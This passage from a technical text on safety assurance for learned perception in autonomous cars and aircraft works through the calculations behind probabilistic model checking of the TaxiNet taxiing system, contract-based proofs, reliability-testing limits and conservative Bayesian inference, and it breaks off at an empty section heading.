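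Salay and colleagues suggest simulating many random drives in the scenario and checking that every crash caused by misperception contains one of the listed sequences. A crash without one shows that the pattern is incomplete. The simulation needs realistic errors, because a team that injects only missed detections will never discover that changing labels are dangerous.

Finally, the budget depends on the rest of the car. Salay and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that replacing the detector changes only the single-frame measurements, not the structure of the argument. Changing the planner or tracker has much wider effects. Suppose the engineers in the case study adjust the tracker to drop a vehicle after five missed frames instead of nine, perhaps to stop the car braking for vehicles that have gone. A crash then takes 10 misses instead of 14, and the bound on the misperception rate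 rises more than sixtyfold, although the detector is the same.

The planner can also change the exposure. Oboril and colleagues warn that their motorway figures come from human drivers and that an automated car may get into dangerous situations more or less often. A planner that leaves longer gaps reduces the exposure, so more misses are tolerable, while one that drives faster increases the exposure and tightens the limit. Whenever the planner changes, the team should therefore recalculate the exposure, repeat the error injection and check the detector against the new limits, even if the detector is unchanged.

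With an end-to-end car, the team can still name dangerous behaviour, but there may be no detector output to which a miss rate could apply. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that earlier applications of STPA to driving mostly covered separate modules and lacked a comprehensive analysis of end-to-end systems. For such a car, the team has to state the requirement on the steering and braking commands themselves, which is close to stating a requirement on the whole system.

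## From component error rates to the probability of system failure

To set a risk budget, engineers start from a dangerous event and work down to a permitted error rate. If they have measured the detector's error rate and know how the rest of the car responds to its errors, they can also work upwards to calculate how often the car will fail.

The camera and the network are hard to model. Nobody can write an equation for every image a street might produce, and the network is usually too large to analyse together with the brakes. A common solution is to replace both with a probabilistic abstraction, a small table that gives the probability of each possible output for each true situation. The engineer then combines the table with ordinary models of the controller and the vehicle's movement.

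### Markov chains

A Markov chain consists of states and the probabilities of moving from one to another. Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the present one, not on how the system got there.

Suppose the braking car loses a pedestrian after four missed images in a row, or 0.4 seconds. A chain for this needs five states: the detector saw the pedestrian in the latest image, has missed once, twice or three times in a row, or has lost the pedestrian. From each of the first four states, a miss, with probability p, moves the car to the next state, and a detection returns it to the first. The car cannot leave the "lost" state, so the failure still counts even if the detector later finds the pedestrian again.

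To calculate the risk, the engineer starts with all the probability on the first state and applies the chain's transition probabilities once per image. With p = 0.1, the probability of having reached "lost" after 30 images is about 0.24%.

A chain can also represent persistent errors, provided that its states record the relevant earlier results. Suppose the detector misses an image with probability 0.5 after a miss but only 0.056 after a detection. It still misses a tenth of images in the long run, but the chance of losing the pedestrian within 30 images rises to about 16%. A chain whose states did not record whether the previous image was missed would give the same probability for this detector as for one that misses a tenth of images independently.

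Probabilistic model checkers do the same calculation for much larger chains. The user supplies the chain and a property written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the car eventually loses the pedestrian". The program adds up the probabilities of all the paths that satisfy the property. Unlike simulation, this has no sampling error, but the answer is only as accurate as the chain.

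### Steering an aircraft with TaxiNet

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. A controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The system fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

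The team divided the positions into five bands and the headings into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it assigned each true class to each estimated class. Engineers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix. The one for heading was:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
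| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, when the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet classifies it as heading left with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304. A second matrix covers position in the same way.

If α(s, y) is the probability that the network outputs estimate y in true state s, g(y) is the controller's command, and f(s, g(y)) is the state that follows, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

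$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y} \alpha(s,y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(s,g(y)) = s']$$

Păsăreanu and colleagues published the whole chain as a program for PRISM, a widely used model checker. The program is short enough that a reader can follow some paths by hand.

### Two wrong turns

Take an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead. The controller wrongly turns right if TaxiNet places the aircraft at the centre but heading left, or places it left of centre and heading either left or straight. The probability of this is

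$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266$$

Here 0.842 and 0.010 are the probabilities that TaxiNet places a centred aircraft at the centre and to the left. The turn moves the aircraft one band to the right and leaves it heading right. Another right turn from there counts as a heading failure, and has probability

$$0.339 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037$$

Multiplying the two gives 0.0098, or 0.98%. Two wrong left turns would also cause a heading failure, but their probability is about 0.0005%, because TaxiNet recognises a leftward heading much more reliably. No other path leads to a heading failure in two moves, so the total stays at 0.98%.

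The calculation also shows which errors matter most. Păsăreanu and colleagues remark that TaxiNet does not mistake one side of the centre line for the other, and this is very nearly true for position (8 of 7,024 off-centre images). But TaxiNet reported a leftward heading for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft was heading right, and nearly all of the two-move risk comes from this error. Its importance cannot be seen from the overall heading accuracy of 70%. To reduce the risk to 0.1% without changing anything else, the engineers would have to cut this error from 10.7% to about 1%.

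### What the chain leaves out

The 1% figure depends on several simplifications. In the listing, a single turn command moves the aircraft from the centre band to the next band and changes its heading by one class. The listing specifies neither a speed nor the duration of a step, so nobody can convert the result into failures per hour. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a more realistic taxiing model, in which the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and has a continuous position and heading.

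The chain also treats errors in position and heading as independent, although glare could easily cause both. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a single matrix for each pair of position and heading would be more precise. It would also need more images, since there are 15 such pairs.

More importantly, the chain draws TaxiNet's output for each image from the table independently of earlier errors, even if the aircraft has barely moved. If a shadow across the taxiway makes TaxiNet report a leftward heading once, it may well do so again, in which case the probability of a second wrong turn is higher than 3.7%.

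Sampling error matters less here. With 1,972 images of an aircraft heading right, the 95% confidence interval for the 10.7% figure is roughly 9.3% to 12.1%. Varying only that figure across this range would give a two-move result between 0.85% and 1.1%. Both ranges assume, as the study does, that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as images encountered in use. If they came from a few sunny afternoons at one airport, the real uncertainty is much larger.

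### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime monitor, which they call a guard. They had extracted rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. Each rule describes a pattern of neuron values that always accompanied a large error in that set. If an image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

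The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. On these, heading accuracy rose from 69.99% to 76%, and position accuracy rose from 62.39% to 65.78%. Although these gains are small, the probability of the same path of two wrong right turns fell by more than half, to 0.237 × 0.018, or 0.43%. Most of the improvement comes from the critical cell, where the error fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. PRISM also computed lower probabilities of both position and heading failures for the guarded system.

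The listing probably overstates how much the guard helps. It treats each new image as an independent attempt, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But an image taken a moment later shows almost the same scene, and a dirty lens would spoil all ten. The listing also keeps the aircraft in place while the system takes more images.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles doubtful images differently, by letting the perception function return a set of possible states instead of one estimate. A shield then limits which actions the controller can take for that set. The abstraction has to give the probability of each set, so the table can become much larger.

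### How certain is the calculated risk?

PRISM treats the entries in the table as exact, although they are estimates. To find a confidence interval for the failure probability, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT, which replaces each entry with an unknown and works out how the failure probability depends on these unknowns. PRISM checked a horizon setting of 30 in less than 0.1 seconds, but FACT could not get beyond a setting of 4 in two hours. In the listing, a setting of 4 allows the aircraft only three moves.

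Even this required the shortcut of leaving out every transition that never occurred in the data, although such transitions may still be possible. TaxiNet never reported a rightward heading in 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the two-move example, this would add only about 0.01 percentage points, and the team found very little difference in the one case they could compute both ways. The omission could matter more for a system with a much lower target.

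Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point to another source of error. Each row of a table covers a range of situations, and performance may vary within that range. Suppose a car's detector finds 99% of obstacles at 10 metres and 81% at 20 metres, and the table lists 90% for the whole range between them. The calculated probability of two consecutive, independent misses is then 1%, but at 20 metres, where a miss may delay braking most, the true probability is 3.6%.

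Their remedy is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, wide enough to cover both the sampling error and the variation within each row. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, which can also leave some choices open. The model checker searches for the worst combination of choices and probabilities. Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on an emergency braking system, with both an artificial detector and the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. They report that their models never overestimated the system's safety, while simpler models did.

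### Bright and dark taxiways

An average over all conditions can also hide a large difference between them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images but 53.87% in dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead in the dark, TaxiNet reported a leftward heading more often (621 images) than the correct one (499).

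They built a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the risk over 40 steps, allowing for a change in lighting halfway through. They assumed that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and used the worst case for the remaining probability.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
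| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled table | Pooled table | 30.7% |

Using the pooled table means assuming that the light could change at random at every step. The resulting risk estimate of 30.7% would be about ten times too high for an airport that used the system only by day, and far too low for one that used it at night.

To join segments without recalculating everything, Watson and colleagues summarise each one with a matrix A and a list b. Entry b gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and A gives the probability of surviving and ending in each other state. Two segments in a row have the summary

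$$(A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1b_2)$$

The second part adds the chance of failing in the first segment to the chance of surviving it and failing in the second segment. This result is exact for the chain because each segment passes on the full distribution of positions. The method is also considerably faster for long trips. Computing the summaries for both lighting conditions took 80 seconds, while a direct PRISM calculation for 64 bright segments took 482 seconds.

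If nobody knows the order in which conditions will occur, Watson and colleagues offer a bound. Suppose a condition φ on the aircraft's starting position guarantees a failure probability of at most ε in any one segment, whatever the light. Suppose also that φ holds again at the end of every segment the aircraft survives. Then the risk over k segments is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

This doesn't require failures in different segments to be independent, because ε applies from every starting position that φ allows. But the premises need careful checking, which the study illustrates with two states from which a segment fails with probability 0.2 and 0.1. The condition φ is that the probability of starting in either state is at most 70%. The study treats ε = 0.15 as valid, but a 70% chance of starting in the riskier state gives a failure probability of 0.17. Over two segments, the true risk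 from that start is 30.1%, which exceeds the 27.8% bound that ε = 0.15 gives. Using ε = 0.17 raises the bound to 31.1%, which covers the true risk.

The bound can be very loose. The smallest value of ε reported for TaxiNet under any mixture of bright and dark is 0.306, so the bound is 84% after five segments. The second case study was a simulated model racing car that locates itself with a laser scanner. Its risk over four right-hand bends was 6.9% from a good start, compared with 33.8% over four left-hand bends. For tracks made up of right-hand bends and straights in any order, the general rule uses ε = 0.13 and gives a bound of 43% over four segments, partly because it allows worse starts.

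Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high percentages literally, because both chains are crude. The comparisons are probably more reliable, so a designer can reasonably conclude that the car needs work on left-hand bends before it races anticlockwise.

### Moving to a new environment

Separate tables help only with conditions someone has anticipated and recorded. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a guarantee calculated in one environment still applies in another.

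Their method starts with ranges of probabilities, as in the braking study. A model checker then calculates a lower limit, 1 − β, on the probability of a safe run. Because the ranges come from a finite sample, the result is a guarantee within a guarantee:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The inner probability is how often the system succeeds, and the outer probability is how often the procedure yields a correct claim. Bensalem and colleagues hoped to obtain essentially this kind of system-level statement, an error bound with a stated confidence.

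The main experiment used an artificial agent that had to reach a target on a 12 × 12 square without hitting two of the walls. The team divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 noisy estimates of the target's position in each one. Starting from the far corner, the agent had a guaranteed success rate of 69%.

Peper and colleagues check a new environment by collecting estimates there. For each tile, they calculate a distribution over the error probabilities that could have produced those estimates. A tile's score is the share of this distribution that lies inside the original ranges, and the environment's score is the median of the tile scores.

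| Environment | Number tested | Observed success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0 |

The separation is perfect, but the shifts are large for a square with sides of 12. The team excluded smaller shifts, which would be the hard cases in practice, because it could not be certain that the original guarantee still applied. The median can also miss local failures. If the network fails on a few tiles around one junction, the median may hardly change because most tiles are unaffected, even though every trip passes through that junction. The study's theorem covers only the most conservative version of the method, not the median.

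The score measures whether the old calculation applies in the new environment. A low score doesn't prove that the new environment is more dangerous, because the network's error probabilities would also fall outside the original ranges if it made far fewer errors there. When the old calculation doesn't apply, the team has to measure the error rates and run the model checker again.

### Contracts between components

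A full Markov chain quickly becomes too large for a system with many components. Engineers can instead give each component an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees a certain behaviour as long as certain assumptions hold. Two components are compatible if the first one's guarantee satisfies the second one's assumptions. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, Delahaye and Caillaud (2008) showed how to attach probabilities to such contracts while still analysing each component separately.

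Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, use an emergency braking system as their example. It measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system, and takes the median. The contracts form a chain:

- Perception reports the distance to within a stated error.
- If the reported distance is below a danger threshold, the controller brakes fully.
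- When the controller brakes fully, the car slows by a stated amount.

A machine-checked proof then has to show that these together prevent a collision. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, only the camera's reading can be outside the permitted error. If it is, it must be the highest or lowest of the three, so the median is still within the permitted error.

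The team can therefore prove the perception contract for those conditions and save its tests for the others. Suppose the conditions hold in 80% of encounters. If the team runs 2,995 error-free tests in the remaining 20%, the failure rate there is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the overall rate is below 0.02%. The same number of error-free tests spread over all encounters would show only that the overall rate is below 0.1%. Vin and colleagues likewise report stronger guarantees than whole-system testing gave with the same amount of computation. The team's gain depends on the manufacturers' promises being true and the 80% figure being accurate.

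Contracts also save work after a change. If the team retrains the camera's network, it must retest perception, but the proof about the controller still holds.

### Adding up the allowances

Suppose contract i fails with probability at most ε_i, and the team has confidence 1 − δ_i in that bound. If the system is safe whenever all the contracts hold, then

$$P(\text{system failure}) \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i \quad\text{with confidence at least}\quad 1-\sum_i \delta_i$$

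For the braking car, bounds of 0.001 for the detector, 0.0005 for the braking logic and 0.0005 for the brakes add up to 2 failures in 1,000 encounters. If each bound has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold is only 85%. To claim 95% overall, the team needs about 98.3% confidence in each bound, which takes roughly 37% more error-free samples.

With many small claims, the sum of the δ_i quickly becomes too large. Peper and colleagues' published algorithm divides its allowance α among the possible estimates within a tile, but apparently not among the tiles. With α = 0.05 and 576 tiles, the allowances add up to far more than 1, so the rule gives no confidence in the whole table. An overall confidence of 95% would require about 99.991% for each tile, which would widen the ranges and weaken the safety guarantee. The rule is pessimistic, so the real confidence may be much higher, but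 the theorem needs a guarantee for the whole table.

None of this assumes that the components fail independently. Assuming independence for the three failures in the example would only change the figure from 0.2% to exactly 0.1999%. The assumption matters much more when one component backs up another, because the engineer then wants to multiply their two small failure probabilities.

### When failures coincide

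Consider a detector and a driver who can each save the situation. Let e(x) be the probability that the detector fails in situation x, and h(x) the probability that the driver does. If nothing else links the two failures, the average over the operational profile is

$$E[e\,h] = E[e]\,E[h] + \mathrm{Cov}(e,h)$$

Multiplying the average failure rates gives only the first term. The covariance is positive when the same situations are difficult for both.

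Suppose 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun. In those encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian 10% of the time and the driver fails to brake 50% of the time. In all other encounters, the rates are 0.1% and 5%. The average failure rates are 0.595% for the detector and 7.25% for the driver, and their product is 0.043%. But both fail together in 0.255% of encounters, almost six times as many. An engineer who knew only the averages could not rule out a joint failure rate as high as 0.595%, which would occur if the driver failed every time the detector did.

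For correlated failures like these, Bensalem and colleagues want a guarantee for each input instead of an average one. Such guarantees are hard to get because robustness proofs cover little of the operating domain. Guarantees for each condition are a workable compromise. In the example, separating low sun from other encounters gives the correct 0.255%, as long as failures within each group are independent. *CUBICS* (2026) has a separate contract for each operating situation, with a degree of belief that changes as evidence arrives. It also suggests using a perception component's guarantees as evidence for the next component's assumptions, but leaves testing this to future work.

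### Testing the calculation on the whole system

Whole-system tests can check the assumptions behind a calculated failure rate. Peper and colleagues compared their model's predictions with closed-loop runs. In the unchanged environment, the model predicted a success rate between 58% and 100%, and the agent always succeeded. A success rate of 60% would also have fit the prediction, so the test was not very demanding. The researchers also found that the model allowed every path the agent took, though it allowed about five times as many transitions as they observed.

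Much of this slack can come from the grid rather than the agent. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile sides from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%. A team that gets a low guaranteed success rate should therefore try a finer grid before redesigning the system, although a finer grid needs more data.

Intermediate events are often easier to test than failures. The TaxiNet chain predicts about 10 heading failures in 1,000 two-move trials, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. The chain also predicts an incorrect right turn on the first move in 26.6% of trials. Even 100 trials would test this reasonably well, since 40 such turns would be very unlikely if the chain were correct.

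The pattern of disagreement helps to locate the mistake. If the share of wrong first turns doesn't match, the table probably doesn't suit that taxiway. If the share matches but the aircraft ends up somewhere unexpected, the model of its movement is wrong. If a second wrong turn follows the first in 20% of cases instead of 3.7%, errors probably persist from one image to the next. The team can then add the previous estimate to the state, as in the chain for the lost pedestrian, and recalculate the risk.

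Păsăreanu and colleagues left validation of their chain in hardware simulation to future work, so the 1% is not a measured property of the aircraft. The same kind of test would be useful for much rarer failures. No practical number of trials can directly confirm a predicted rate of one in a billion, but if that figure is the product of three steps with a probability of one in a thousand each, a team can test each step. The team also has to test whether one step makes the next more likely, because multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the steps are independent.

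## Weighing the two kinds of evidence together

The team behind the braking car may now have two results that bear on the same claim. One is a failure probability for the car, calculated from the detector's error rates and a model of everything around the detector. The other is a record of whole-system trials without a collision. The record depends on fewer assumptions, but it is probably too short to support the claim alone. The rarer the failures are supposed to be, the more trials the team would need.

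### The limits of testing for rare failures

The most often quoted requirement for critical computers in civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They doubt that anyone can demonstrate that complex software meets this requirement.

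Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also be too few for a good estimate.

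Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total running time rose nearly 12-fold. Testers find the frequent faults early and are left with the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system.

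The figures for cars are less extreme. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the fatality rate of American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, when some fatalities have occurred, takes about 5 billion miles. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive 275 million miles, but by then the public has already borne the risk and the software has probably changed.

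Zhao and colleagues warn against measuring safety by how often a safety driver takes over, even though takeovers are more frequent events. Drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss real danger. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and become less likely to intervene when they should.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing cannot support the whole claim, other evidence has to support part of it. Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence, but it involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the probability that the system fails, which is usually unknown, from the assessor's confidence about that probability, which depends on the evidence. If an assessor is 90% confident that the car fails in at most 1 encounter in 100,000, the 90% is the confidence and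 the 1 in 100,000 is a limit on the probability of failure.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, so the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the trials begin. Few people can justify such a distribution, and many choose a standard curve for convenience. When the trials produce few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

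In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior distribution, only a confidence θ, based on component analysis and design evidence, that the system's failure probability is at most ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and the system has completed n independent trials without failure. A system with failure probability x would produce such a record with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The worst case follows in three steps:

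- The assessor has to place probability θ somewhere at or below ε. The worst place is ε itself, because it makes the clean record least likely among those values.
- The remaining 1 − θ does most damage just above p. There the claim is false, but a clean record is as likely as it can be for a system that violates the claim.
- None of it goes between ε and p, because any probability there would support the claim.

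Bayes' theorem then gives the smallest confidence that the assessor can be left with:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For the braking car, take θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁵ and p = 10⁻⁴. To reach 95% confidence, the team needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.9}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-4}}\right)} = \frac{0.7472}{0.0000900} \approx 8{,}300$$

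trials without failure. The error-free-sample formula, which uses no prior, requires about 29,960. The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, because the classical figure limits how often an unacceptable car would pass the test, while the Bayesian one is the probability that this car is acceptable. Regulators use both to make the same sort of decision, so the comparison is still useful.

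The saving is large because most of the required confidence was there before the trials began. A θ of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the trials only have to roughly double the odds.

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8,300 |
| 0.8 | 17,300 |
| 0.5 | 32,700 |
| 0.1 | 57,100 |

When θ is below about 0.56, the team needs more trials than the classical formula requires. When θ is 0.95, it needs no trials, which should worry a regulator because the claim then depends entirely on the prior.

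The choice of ε matters less, provided it is well below p. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ lowers the number of trials needed from 8,300 to only about 7,500, but raising it to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increases the number to about 14,900. No number of trials can support a bound tighter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the probability is spread below ε.

For aircraft, with the same θ, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and p = 10⁻⁹ per hour, the requirement falls from 3 billion failure-free hours to about 830 million, which is still about 95,000 years. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion that combining evidence raises the level engineers can validate, but not by enough to solve the problem.

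### What could justify θ

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, among those that passed similar checks, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor then lowers that figure to allow for poor records. This method works reasonably well for railway signalling or reactor shutdown systems, but few learned components have long records, and a new version may behave quite differently from the last.

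They therefore put more weight on safety subsystems that contain no learned model, such as a simple channel that stops the vehicle. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by contrast, offers its estimate of the learned component's error rate as prior knowledge for the system-level calculation.

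There is a gap in that second route, because θ concerns the failure probability of the whole car. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, who apply CBI to a classifier in a vehicle's monitoring system, acknowledge that their examples don't yet connect its error rate to hazards on the road. To get from one to the other, the assessor needs the hazard analysis and the linking argument, and has to admit some doubt about each. Suppose the doubts are:

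- 1% that the detector's rate of dangerous gaps is higher than the tests suggest
- 4% that the linking argument contains a mistake
- 5% that the hazard analysis has missed something important

The total doubt is at most 10%, so θ can be 0.9. Even perfect knowledge of the detector would raise θ only to 0.91, so another review of the hazard list would probably help more than another hundred thousand images.

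The last two figures are judgements. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal elicitation, in which experts see the evidence and say, for instance, how surprised they would be by particular failures. Such methods can reduce bias and leave a record that others can check, but they don't reveal a correct value of θ.

Even the 1% needs care, because 99% classical confidence from component tests is not a 99% probability. Zhao and colleagues show that the two are almost equal for failure-free data if every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, but that prior also has to be defended. The team must also avoid counting evidence twice. If simulated drives helped to justify θ, only new drives can count towards n.

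Establishing the prior also takes testing. To save some 21,700 whole-system trials, the team has to run the detector through about 300,000 encounters without error, the number required to support a limit of 1 dangerous gap in 100,000. This is worthwhile only because component tests cost so much less than whole-system trials.

### What one failure does

Suppose the car completes its 8,300 trials and then hits a pedestrian in the next one. A failure rate of about 1 in 8,300 encounters best explains this result, and that rate is just above the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000.

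On the favourable side, the worst case before the failure was a car that fails as often as ε allows, but now it is a car that should hardly ever fail, because the collision is least likely with such a car. If the assessor's evidence doesn't rule out a car that never fails, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. The assessor can usually rule it out, because tyres burst and brakes leak. If the evidence supports a minimum failure rate of 1 in 10 million encounters, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 2%.

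To get back to 95%, the team would need about 68,300 more trials without failure, for a total of 76,600. The classical formula requires only about 47,400 from a team that planned in advance to allow one failure. A strong prior therefore reduces testing when the trials go well and increases it when they don't. The number of extra trials also depends on the floor, which nobody can measure very well, and each tenfold reduction in the floor adds about 23,000 trials.

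Salako and Muhammad separate false positives from false negatives and find that a single failure can leave an assessor with no confidence, even with a floor on the overall failure rate. This can happen when the assessor's evidence is compatible with every acceptable classifier making only false positives. One false negative would then rule out all the acceptable classifiers, and no amount of further testing could restore the claim. Evidence that both kinds of error occur at some minimum rate removes this problem, but regaining confidence can still take about a thousand times more trials than a calculation that ignores the type of failure would suggest. If the braking car's log doesn't distinguish missing a pedestrian from braking for nothing, a statistician who tries to be careful may therefore still reach an optimistic conclusion.

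### From trials to road miles

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied CBI to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In the paper's example, a company aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With 90% prior confidence that the company has met its goal, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. With 10% prior confidence, the distance rises to 476 million miles.

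The figure of 69 million miles assumes that someone is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car causes about one fatality in 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that verified safety channels without learned models might support such a belief. That is a lot of confidence to place in a simple backup channel, particularly if it uses the same cameras as the main system.

Once fatalities have occurred, the comparison reverses, and CBI requires more miles than a flat prior. The 2020 study uses an example with 43 fatalities, roughly the number expected over Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion miles. To support a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, a flat prior requires 6.4 billion miles and CBI requires 79 billion. Most of the difference comes from the floor of one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, because cars that safe would be very unlikely to produce 43 deaths.

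These calculations also assume that the car stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which uses CBI in its arguments, requires the tests to cover the same software version as the claim. Zhao and colleagues relax the assumption by adding a second belief, the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new one needs another 19 million miles if that confidence is 99%. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. The calculation includes no prior confidence in the new version itself, only a fairly weak comparison with the old one.

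### When clean records stop helping

The formula treats the trials as independent, so near-copies of the same simulated scene add little, just as successive video frames do.

Doubt about whether tests are independent can also make confidence fall as failure-free tests accumulate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this eventually happens when the assessor is not certain of independence. Salako and Muhammad find the same for their classifier, with confidence first rising and then declining towards zero. Even a system with a failure probability of ε should eventually fail if its trials are independent. After an extremely long record without failures, a better explanation may be that successes come in long runs and the system has so far met only easy conditions. Such a system could still have an unacceptable failure rate overall.

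A car tested through one dry summer could have this kind of record. More dry days would add little evidence, but driving it through a wet November would test the alternative explanation.

### Two-legged arguments

CBI feeds one kind of evidence into the other. A team can instead build two separate arguments for the same claim, so that the claim may still have support if one argument is wrong. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood, and later Littlewood and David Wright, used probability to study how much confidence these "two-legged" arguments add.

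*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives the example of a claim that a system is fit for use, supported by conclusive tests and formal verification. The two arguments are alternatives if each is enough alone, so losing one still leaves some confidence in the claim. They are complementary if each covers only part of the claim, in which case both are needed.

This distinction is easy to miss in practice. In the assurance case sketched for the braking car, component tests put an upper limit on the rate of long detection gaps, and system tests cover encounters without such gaps. These arguments are complementary, so 10% doubt in each could add up to 20% overall. To have two legs, the team would need a linking argument that extends the component analysis to the collision rate, and enough system trials to support the same collision rate on their own.

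Suppose the team has both, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. The claim is in danger only if both are, and the probability of that is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ unsound}) = P(A \text{ unsound}) \times P(B \text{ unsound} \mid A \text{ unsound})$$

If there is a 10% doubt about each leg and the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If whatever undermines the first leg always undermines the second, adding the second leg leaves the doubt at 10%.

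Engineers have faced the same problem with software. Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions won't fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence of some gain over a single version. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at very low failure rates, and they refuse to assume it. Arguments are even harder to test than programs, so a team has little basis for claiming the full reduction to 1%.

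### Shared causes of doubt

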